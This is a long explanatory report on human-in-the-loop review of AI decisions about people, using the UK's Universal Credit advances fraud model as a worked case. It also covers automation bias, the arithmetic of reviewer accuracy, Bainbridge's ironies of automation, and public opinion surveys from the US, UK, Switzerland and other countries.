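# Human-in-the-loop design for AI decision systems: public understanding, acceptance and accountability

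## What a human in the loop is and what it is meant to do

A human in the loop is a person who must make, approve or correct a decision before an AI system's output takes effect. Organisations often promise one when they use AI to help make decisions about people, for instance on visas, benefits, loans, jobs, bail or medical treatment. The phrase covers several ways of dividing the work between person and machine, and people expect the human to serve more than one purpose.

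*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 transparency record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes one such system in some detail. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age, and new claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. Some requests are fraudulent, so a machine-learning model trained on the outcomes of past advances estimates the probability of fraud before DWP pays any money. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, who examines the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the risk rating or know that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against human bias.

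In this example, the claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The employee is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who pays an advance that the model flagged is making an override, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. This override is unusual because the reviewer does not know about the flag. A reviewer who turned down every flagged request without reading it would be rubber-stamping. Lawyers call a decision without meaningful human involvement a "solely automated decision". Involvement is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result.

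DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" in its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). This is true of refusals, because the model cannot turn anyone down. But reviewers see only some requests, because DWP automatically approves any that its fraud controls don't flag. Flagging itself also delays claimants, with a median wait one day longer for those whose flagged requests turn out to be fine. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers rejected flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. Reviewers can prevent wrong refusals, but they cannot correct an imbalance in who gets checked. DWP retrained the model to address that.

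The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the same worry about nationality. According to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the watchdog closed the matter in August 2026 after DWP data, some of it classified, satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model.

DWP has since given similar assurances about other uses of AI. In October 2026 it told MPs that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Because of the word "directly", this denial would not cover a model that sends cases to a caseworker, who may then refer them on. A month later, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to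 pick Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions.

### Four arrangements and a different meaning

The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends and a person decides | There is no decision | A physician chooses among treatment plans that software proposes |
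| The AI decides and a person approves | The AI's decision waits | Software drafts a visa refusal and an official signs it |
| The AI acts and a person monitors | The AI's decision stands | A safety driver sits in a self-driving car |
| The AI acts and a person reviews on appeal | The AI's decision stands | A lender refuses a loan automatically and looks again if the applicant objects |

Strictly, a human is in the loop only if the system's output cannot take effect until that person acts on it. Someone who monitors a system that acts by default, and who can intervene, is a human on the loop. Someone who hears appeals is further removed from the decision, because it has already taken effect and the reviewer sees only the cases of people who knew they could object and did.

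Deciding with the help of an AI recommendation is clearly different in principle from approving a decision that the AI has made, but the difference can disappear in practice. If reviewers accept whatever the software proposes because the software proposed it, both amount to automation. The researcher Ben Wagner has called this "quasi-automation", a term that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to assume that the system is in effect running by itself, and to design their oversight accordingly.

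Researchers do not agree on the labels. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024), Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues keep "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people correct it, such as a video recommender that takes feedback. They prefer "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI assists, such as software that warns a physician who is about to prescribe oral steroids that the patient has diabetes. They see the critical difference as the fact that the physician would be prescribing with or without the software. This difference changes how the system should be evaluated. Accuracy may be a fair measure of the recommender, but the medical software needs a test of whether patients do better when physicians have it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, calls the assisting role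 "algorithm-in-the-loop" decision-making.

Natarajan and colleagues classify fraud detection, in which an AI flags transactions and people confirm them, as automation. DWP describes nearly the same set-up as human decision-making. Each description is partly right, because the model largely determines whom DWP checks and the reviewer decides which of those people get paid.

In machine learning, the phrase often refers instead to a person who teaches the model. In active learning, for example, the software selects the examples with the most uncertain predictions for a person to label, so that the model learns more from fewer labels. The labels improve later versions of the model but don't help someone about whom the current version has just produced a wrong output. Some definitions combine the two meanings. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative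 Work* (2023) defines the human in the loop as a set of oversight mechanisms at different stages of a system's life, from data collection to use. Under a definition that broad, a company could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop because contractors once labelled its training data.

The DWP system has people in both roles. Its model is trained on the outcomes of past advances, so a reviewer's refusal may later become a training example.

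### From control engineering to decisions about people

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineers who worked on controlling machines at a distance. Thomas Sheridan and colleagues distinguished direct teleoperation, in which a person steers the remote machine, from supervisory control, in which the machine runs its own control circuit while a person monitors it and can take over or reprogram it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to this work and suggests that Sheridan's diagram of the set-up may be one of the earliest to show a loop.

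Researchers on aviation and other automated systems later described "levels of automation", which rank systems by how much they leave to the person. The schemes differ in detail, but in Wilson and colleagues' reading, the levels usually differ in whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person has contributed, and in whether it acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction. Charles Billings, writing on aircraft in 1991, described "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished the functions that a machine can take over, from handling information to deciding and acting. This distinction suits the DWP example, where software chooses the cases for checking and a person decides each one.

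Writers on military systems, aviation and vehicles added the term "on the loop" for a person who can intervene but does not have to. In a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a human must initiate the action, can abort it or has no part in it. The same terms now describe decisions about benefits and credit, but Wilson and colleagues argue that they do not fit there.

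Sheridan's diagram shows an actual loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a controller works out what to do, and instructions go back to the motors that act on those surroundings. Engineers can extend this loop to run through a person. A decision system has no such loop. It takes in information from many places and produces a decision, but nobody routinely expects the result to flow back to each source. For example, DWP's statistics count a flag as correct if the reviewer then refused the advance. Unless the claimant appeals, no later evidence has to come back to show whether the reviewer was right.

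Everyday usage adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act, while a person in a control loop gives instructions. A promise of a human in the loop can therefore suggest control when an organisation has only arranged for someone to see the output. Wilson and colleagues call using such language to make a system look good "humanwashing". They accept that a loop does exist in one case, when people's feedback repeatedly trains a model, but its purpose is learning and it provides no oversight. They reject the proposal to speak instead of computers in the loop, with humans at the centre, because it still assumes that there is a loop.

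A reviewer can stop a wrongful refusal even when the process provides no feedback afterwards. But reviewers who never find out which of their decisions were mistaken have little chance of getting better. An organisation can create slower feedback by other means, as DWP does when it compares outcomes across groups and retrains its model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-generated report. Systemic oversight, which covers work like DWP's, looks for patterns across many cases and leads to changes in the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A human in the loop, in the sense used for decisions about people, belongs to the real-time layer.

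### What people expect of the reviewer

People hope for three things from a reviewer: fewer errors, someone answerable for the decision, and acceptance by the public and by staff.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways a person can reduce harm. First, the person can take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Second, the person can detect errors in outputs that look normal and decide whether to override them. Third, the person and the AI can achieve synergy, where the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged, so that the two together do better than either would alone. Organisations that promise a human in the loop rarely specify which of these they mean.

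Human reviewers can miss a system's mistakes because of automation bias, or replace its correct answers with worse ones because of algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a caseworker might accept a "high risk" rating and skim past a payslip that shows the rating is mistaken. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when the algorithm is more accurate than people.

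DWP hides the risk rating from its reviewers, which should make automation bias less likely but also prevents them from examining the model's reasoning. EDPS, by contrast, recommends that systems give reviewers a confidence score and a clear rationale. It also lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with full power to approve or refuse may still fail the last condition if managers reward speed.

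DWP's published figures do not show whether its reviewers reduce errors. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control sample, but it judges this by the reviewers' own decisions, so the comparison tests the model's targeting and assumes the reviewers are right. In a letter to MPs, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected after review. Calculating how often reviewers override the model would also require the number of flagged requests that staff approved, and even that rate would not show how often the reviewers were right to override it.

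A human in the loop can also make someone answerable for a decision. DWP says that a human makes every payment decision and that claimants can appeal in the standard way, with no special process for the model. This gives claimants a person to challenge, but it can also make the software harder to contest. The campaign group Foxglove reported in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that after three years it could not prove that the algorithm had made any decision about a claim, because a caseworker reviewed every case and appeared to determine the result. EDPS warns against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Gaube and colleagues consider the worst failure to be oversight that makes people responsible without enabling them to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

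Acceptance depends on what people believe about a decision. Researchers often measure perceived procedural fairness, which is how fair people think the decision process was, regardless of the outcome. A claimant who loses an advance may still think the process was fair because somebody read the file. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should obey the decision-maker. Staff also have to accept the arrangement, since they must work with the AI's output or find ways around it.

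Better decisions, perceived fairness and accountability each need separate evidence. A reviewer who approved every AI decision without checking it could still convince the public that the process was fair and that someone was accountable, as long as nobody found out. Higher trust in reviewed decisions is therefore no evidence that the decisions are better. Similarly, a trial showing that reviewers catch errors would not establish that claimants find the process fair, or that anyone will answer for the errors that remain.

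## Theory: when a reviewer should help and when not

Whether a reviewer makes decisions more accurate depends on how good the AI is, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many of its correct answers the reviewer spoils. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a benefit advance, and suppose the AI gets it right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The final decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*d*. Adding the two gives

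joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The AI alone has accuracy *a*, so the reviewer helps only if

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

In other words, the reviewer has to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly changes one in twenty of its correct answers (*f* = 0.05). The table shows the results over 10,000 decisions.

| | AI is right 90% of the time | AI is right 99% of the time |
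|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 500 | 50 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | 450 | 495 |
| Joint accuracy | 90.5% | 94.55% |

The same reviewer slightly improves the weaker AI and makes the stronger one much worse. This reviewer breaks even when the AI's accuracy is *d*/(*d* + *f*), or about 91%. They would do harm with the 99% system even if they caught every error, because they would correct 100 errors and introduce 495. A reviewer who catches half of that system's errors does net harm if they spoil more than about one correct answer in 200.

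In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so a reviewer helps only if more than half of their overrides are right. In the example, 53% of overrides are right with the weaker AI and 9% with the stronger one.

The same arithmetic applies whoever does the overriding. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) applied it to AI models overriding other AI models on 150 competition mathematics questions. They let eight further attempts overrule a model's original answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the attempts were computer programs written by the model, raising the requirement from five agreeing attempts to six cut newly introduced errors from 0.67 per 100 cases to zero, while corrections fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. A stricter rule for overriding can therefore improve the overall result. Ma and Zhang also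 note that a combination should not be justified only by beating the weaker partner, because the stronger partner might do better alone. For example, a caseworker with software may do better than a caseworker alone but worse than the software alone.

### Suspicion, trust and a second reviewer

It is hard to raise *d* without raising *f*, because a more suspicious reviewer overrides more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general willingness to take advice. They assume that people who already agree with the AI do not change their minds. Under this assumption, a reviewer can correct an AI error only if they would have been right unaided and keep their answer, and can spoil a correct output only if they would have been wrong unaided and reject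 the advice. So someone who is right 80% of the time unaided can catch at most 80% of the AI's errors, and reaches that limit only by rejecting its advice whenever they disagree.

A reviewer with perfect judgment would never lower accuracy on average, because they could always accept the AI's answer when in doubt. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of any given output, so the reviewer should override it only on evidence at least 99 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. But according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation has generally found that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. In the formula, *f* falls too slowly as the AI improves.

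Berger and colleagues propose a design in which a person and the AI decide separately, so it does not depend on people judging the AI's advice. If the two disagree, a second person breaks the tie, so the AI is overruled only when both people contradict it. If each person is right 80% of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent, the pair corrects 64% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 4% of its correct answers. This moves the break-even point, below which the design improves on the AI alone, to an AI accuracy of about 94%. With two people who are each right 90% of the time, it is nearly 99%.

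Real mistakes are not independent. When Berger and colleagues simulated the design with ten existing datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to predictions of rearrest, tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. The design still beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be expensive for a benefits office.

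### Costs, private knowledge and questions without a right answer

The formula counts all errors equally. With the 99% system, the reviewer introduces almost ten errors for each one corrected, but review could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were more than ten times as harmful as the introduced ones. If an agency sends only refusals to a reviewer, each correction reverses a wrongful refusal and each mistake causes a wrongful payment. A wrongful refusal might leave a family without money for food, while the agency might recover a wrongful payment later. An organisation that defends its reviewers on these grounds should be able to say how much worse it considers one kind of error than the other.

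The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed traits of the reviewer, although they depend on what the reviewer knows. A caseworker who calls an applicant may learn that the "undeclared income" in a bank statement was a loan from a relative. A reviewer who has facts the AI lacks can catch more errors without becoming more suspicious in general.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. They assume people treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even when it isn't. For example, a physician and a diagnostic program may rely on the same blood test. If the physician takes the program's agreement as a second opinion, they count the test twice and become too confident.

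In this model, when the overlap is small, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, until the AI is good enough to do better by itself. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the combination is best only once the AI has improved. When the overlap is large, the combination is never best, so the person should decide alone while the AI is weak and the AI should decide alone once it is strong. If AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best, whatever the overlap. The accuracy case for a reviewer is therefore weakest when the reviewer sees only data the AI has already processed.

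Some decisions have no correct answer to check them against. Gaube and colleagues include judgments about justice and fairness among the tasks of oversight. For example, whether a bereavement excuses a missed deadline depends partly on what the rules ought to achieve. An official who grants the exception has not corrected an error as the formula defines it, and nobody can calculate the official's *d*.

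### Bainbridge and the problem of rare errors

In the worked example, the reviewer catches half of the errors whether the AI gets one in ten decisions wrong or one in a hundred. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic reason to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

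Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers may try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Caseworkers who must tick a box to confirm that they have considered a file could do so just as absently.

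Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost them, and has to step in when something is already wrong and the work is harder than usual. Knowledge also develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on training. Her remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift and practice on simulators.

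She also identified a problem that training cannot solve. If an organisation installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, the person checking it has no sound basis for deciding which of its answers to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the same problem in some areas of AI-based medical diagnosis, where experts oversee software that is meant to overcome their own imperfections.

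Some of these arguments apply better than others to decisions about people. The half-hour limit applies most directly to someone on the loop, who watches a screen and waits. A reviewer in the loop has to act on every case, although the task can become nearly as monotonous. Bainbridge called the task impossible on the assumption that the computer works too fast for anyone to check, but a caseworker with an hour to spare can recalculate a benefit payment. The problem is more serious for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the reviewer cannot look up the answer. The argument about lost skill applies wherever reviewers stop making decisions from scratch.

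Later research on visual search supports the claim that people miss rare things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in baggage scans or particular letters on a screen. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, making targets rarer was enough to raise the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%. False alarms usually fell too. A reviewer who behaved like this would catch fewer errors but also overturn fewer correct answers, and would drift towards accepting everything.

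Smaller studies in the analysis tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Telling reviewers how each case turned out may therefore not be enough to keep them alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, and researchers have found the effect difficult to reduce.

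*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation closer to Bainbridge's. Sixty participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If inattention is the main cause, asking reviewers to be more suspicious will not help much. But searching for a letter is far simpler than reading a case file, and later sections cover what happens when people review actual AI outputs.

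### Why a sensible reviewer would check less

Reviewers may also check less because checking is no longer worth the effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise the total time lost, including time lost later to missed errors. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it leads to 600 minutes of lost time. The worker should then stop checking altogether once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

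Above that threshold, the time worth spending shrinks as errors become rarer. By Lijo's formulas, the worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% contain errors, and would catch about 92% of the errors. If 1% contain errors, the worker should spend about 50 seconds on each draft and would catch about 15%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI therefore saves the worker time but doesn't improve the finished work, until errors are so rare that drafts are not worth checking.

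By the accuracy formula, a reviewer who catches 15% of errors would raise a 99% accurate AI to 99.15% at most, and only if they never made a correct answer wrong. The worker in Lijo's model also considers the full harm of a missed error, even when it falls on someone else, whereas a reviewer with a daily quota may not. If the worker considered a missed error only as bad as losing 60 minutes, they would not check at all when the AI was right 90% of the time.

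Overestimating the AI makes this worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide their effort among projects according to how capable they think the AI is. A better AI improves the joint result if workers judge it correctly, but if they overrate it, they withdraw so much effort that, over some range, a better AI makes the result worse. Suppose an AI improves from 90% to 94% accuracy, and its reviewer, who used to catch half its errors and never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, stops checking. Joint accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. The paper also cites a model of employment contracts by Bastani and Cachon, in which more reliable AI can make it harder for employers to motivate workers to stay vigilant.

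Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf and ask for permission along the way. Users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, and relying on the agent erodes the skills they need to judge it. They want developers to build in pauses that prompt critical thought, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their expertise. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that professionals maintain expertise partly by consulting each other, and may do so less if an AI's output looks certain. Both papers argue for changing how people work with AI, but neither tests whether the proposed changes would raise *d*.

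### Arguments for a reviewer that do not rest on accuracy

Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". Others argue that people subject to a decision are owed a human decision-maker even if the reviewer adds nothing to accuracy. A useful test of these arguments is to suppose that the reviewer almost never changes a result, either because the AI is so good that a careful reviewer rarely finds a reason to intervene or because the reviewer is rubber-stamping. The override rate would look the same in both cases, but the arguments would not hold equally well.

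The argument from dignity is that people whose income or liberty is at stake should not have their case settled without anyone considering them as individuals. They should be able to explain their situation to someone who can understand it. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) make a related case for empathy, using the example of a teacher who talks to a student with poor results, learns of problems at home, and offers extended deadlines or another form of assessment. Empathy matters here because it changes what happens to the student. Most of that benefit would disappear if reviewers almost never changed anything.

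Being heard can have value even when the decision stays the same. An appeal judge who rejects nearly every appeal has still heard the appellants, provided that a good enough argument would have succeeded. This case for human review therefore depends on a careful reviewer, since one who rubber-stamps decisions offers only the appearance of a hearing. It also requires more than most promises of a human in the loop, because an official who silently reads a file has not heard from anyone. An interview or a proper appeal might serve dignity better than a signature on every decision.

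Procedural justice is the idea that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people are more willing to accept decisions and obey authorities when they consider the process fair. In his account, people judge fairness by whether they had a chance to speak, whether the authority was neutral, whether it treated them with respect, and whether they trusted its motives. A human reviewer seems better able than software to listen and show respect, but people might see software as more neutral if they believe it applies the same rules to everyone.

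This theory concerns what people perceive, so it can explain their acceptance even if the reviewer never changes a result. That also makes it a weak justification for having a reviewer, because acceptance gained through rubber-stamping depends on misleading people. Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms.

The remaining argument is that someone should be able to give reasons. Corrêa and colleagues describe accountability as a duty to justify decisions and answer for their effects. They add that AI systems cannot be liable because they have no legal personality, whereas people can be made to compensate victims, and that prospect can deter them. Compensation does not require a reviewer in each case, since the law can make the organisation pay. Making a reviewer liable without giving them real control over the system risks creating a moral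 crumple zone, in which the reviewer takes the blame for the system's failures.

Justification requires a person who understands the case. A reviewer who agrees with the AI 99% of the time can still explain each decision, as long as they have examined the evidence and reached the conclusion themselves. One who can say only that the system produced a high risk score is reporting the result without justifying it. The need for justification is therefore a reason to have a reviewer even when overrides are rare. But the reviewer has to study every case closely enough to defend the outcome, including the great majority in which the AI was right, whereas Lijo's worker would spend less than a minute on each.

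## Surveys: what the public knows and wants

In recent US polls, large majorities want to be able to reach a human when an AI system makes a decision about them. Far fewer accept any use of AI in such decisions, even if a human makes the final decision. Few people in Britain have heard of AI that assesses benefit claims or loan applications. No published survey seems to have asked the public what "a human in the loop" does.

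### What people ask for

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University polled 2,122 US adults in spring 2026 about a legal right to deal with a person instead of an algorithm. The Independent reported in *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) that 79% wanted this right in medical and mental health care, and the same share wanted it when an AI "decides against you". The figure was 76% for legal proceedings, 74% for education and essential services, and about 73% for government. Support crossed party lines and included people who use AI every day. The article paraphrases the questions, so it is unclear whether respondents wanted a person to make the decision, check it, or just answer the phone.

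*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers University survey that asked 5,154 US adults how large a role AI should have. The survey ran online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients get a medical procedure first. Only 34% would let it assist with hiring without making the final decision, and only 26% would let it assist with parole. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI at all.

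The two results are compatible, because someone who wants no AI in hiring would presumably also want the right to a human if an employer used it anyway. Large majority support for a right to a human therefore doesn't mean that most people support AI with human review. Organisations usually promise that AI will assist and a person will decide. In the Rutgers survey, about a third of people supported this arrangement for hiring and about a quarter for parole.

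*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. About two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute between October 25 and November 24, 2024. In the survey, 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. Respondents could choose several things that would make them more comfortable. Laws and regulations were the most common choice, at 72%, followed by procedures for appealing AI decisions, at 65%, while 61% chose information about how a system had reached its decision.

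Appeals are a weaker safeguard than a human in the loop, but they require much less human work because a person reviews only disputed cases. Their popularity suggests that at least some of the demand for a human comes from people wanting a way to complain.

The researchers also told people that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions. 62% said an explanation should always accompany a decision, including 37% who said that humans should always decide and be able to explain why. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. People aged 55 and over most often chose the option that humans should always decide. Those aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it made the system less accurate.

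People who want a human involved may not trust that person to challenge the software. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 60% said AI for assessing welfare eligibility could lead to overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgment. For AI that assesses loan applicants, 57% had this worry, and for AI that looks for cancer risk in scans, 64% did. This is close to a fear of automation bias. Some respondents also doubted unaided officials. Only 23% expected AI to be more accurate than welfare officers, but 39% thought it would be less likely to discriminate, and the same share thought it would reduce human error.

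### Differences between countries

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked Swiss residents to choose among four levels of human control: a human decides alone, a human decides with AI assistance, the AI decides but a human can intervene, or the AI decides alone. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%.

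Both later figures are well below the 45% to 54% of Americans who wanted no AI in the Rutgers survey. But the two teams asked about different decisions, three years apart, so the gap may have little to do with nationality. The Swiss data are also more than three years old. They show that attitudes can harden as a technology becomes more familiar, although two surveys cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change.

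*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) compared the UK and Japan using online panel surveys from November 2024. It analysed the answers of 987 of the 1,322 respondents in the UK and 2,157 of the 2,611 respondents in Japan, excluding those who had not answered every relevant question. Respondents rated their support for "AI performing simple routine tasks in public administration", and then for AI performing complex tasks, from 1 to 5. Average support in the UK was 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. In Japan it was 3.08 and 2.75.

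The paper describes people in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine administration. That is a generous reading of the British figures, because only Japanese support for simple tasks exceeded the scale's midpoint of 3. The question's introduction also referred to "uses of AI in politics", which may have made people think of something more contentious than processing forms. Respondents had to decide for themselves which tasks counted as complex.

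General opinions about AI predicted support better than trust in government did. In the UK, each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that AI has many beneficial uses was associated with 0.36 points more support for using it in simple tasks. Each extra point of trust in government was associated with only 0.06 points more. Adding a human reviewer may therefore do little to win over people who dislike AI in general. Pickering and colleagues did not ask about reviewers, but they cite work by Haesevoets and colleagues that found that British people strongly preferred AI to make recommendations and an official to decide.

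For most of the world, the evidence is about AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. People who are optimistic about AI may still want a human to decide their case, as the daily AI users in the Johns Hopkins poll did.

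*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. The United States was the most studied country, covered by 28% of the publications, followed by Germany, the UK, China, Australia, Japan, India and South Korea. No African or Latin American country was among the top eight. About 39% of the publications dealt with AI in general, and only 18 dealt with automated decision-making.

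### What people know about AI decisions

People are much more aware of AI that they can see, or that appears in the news, than of AI that may make decisions about them. The British figures in the table come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which asked whether people had heard of each use. The Dutch figures come from an April 2025 survey of 1,480 residents for the Dutch data protection authority, as described in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*. The Dutch respondents read short scenarios and judged how likely it was that each involved an algorithm using personal data.

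| Use of AI | Country | Share aware of it or thinking it probable |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | UK | 93% |
| Facial recognition in policing | UK | 90% |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | UK | 24% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | UK | 18% |
| Adverts that follow a person's web searches | Netherlands | 87% |
| A shopping centre camera that flags someone as a suspect | Netherlands | 50% |
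| Repeated rejections by large employers | Netherlands | 39% |
| Never being invited to view social housing | Netherlands | 36% |

When the British survey took place, DWP was already using its model to choose which Universal Credit advances to check, yet fewer than one in five people had heard of AI in welfare assessment. The Dutch figures are harder to interpret because employers turn people down for many reasons, so a respondent who doubted that an algorithm was involved may have been right. The housing scenario came from a real case in which software miscalculated a man's income and excluded him from viewings. He found out only after requesting his data.

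People who do not know that an AI system assessed them have no reason to ask for a human. People often do not challenge even an obviously bad decision. In the Dutch survey, 19% said an organisation had made a decision against them without being able to explain it. Of these, 39% did not complain, and among those who did not, 31% did not know they could. This weakens human review that happens only on appeal, including the appeals that reassured 65% of the British respondents.

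Using AI does not seem to teach people much about it. The Rutgers team asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. On average they got 48% right, and guessing would give about 50%. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all respondents.

Disclosure is popular, but it would address only part of the problem. In the same survey, 76% said employers should tell workers and applicants when AI evaluates them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Applicants told only that AI was involved would still not know what the human did.

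### What "a human in the loop" promises

The closest thing to a test of public understanding concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which generally lets people demand human intervention when an organisation makes an important decision about them entirely by automated means. According to PPC Land, 37% of the Dutch respondents did not know this. Even in the group with the best digital skills, 40% wrongly believed they had no such right.

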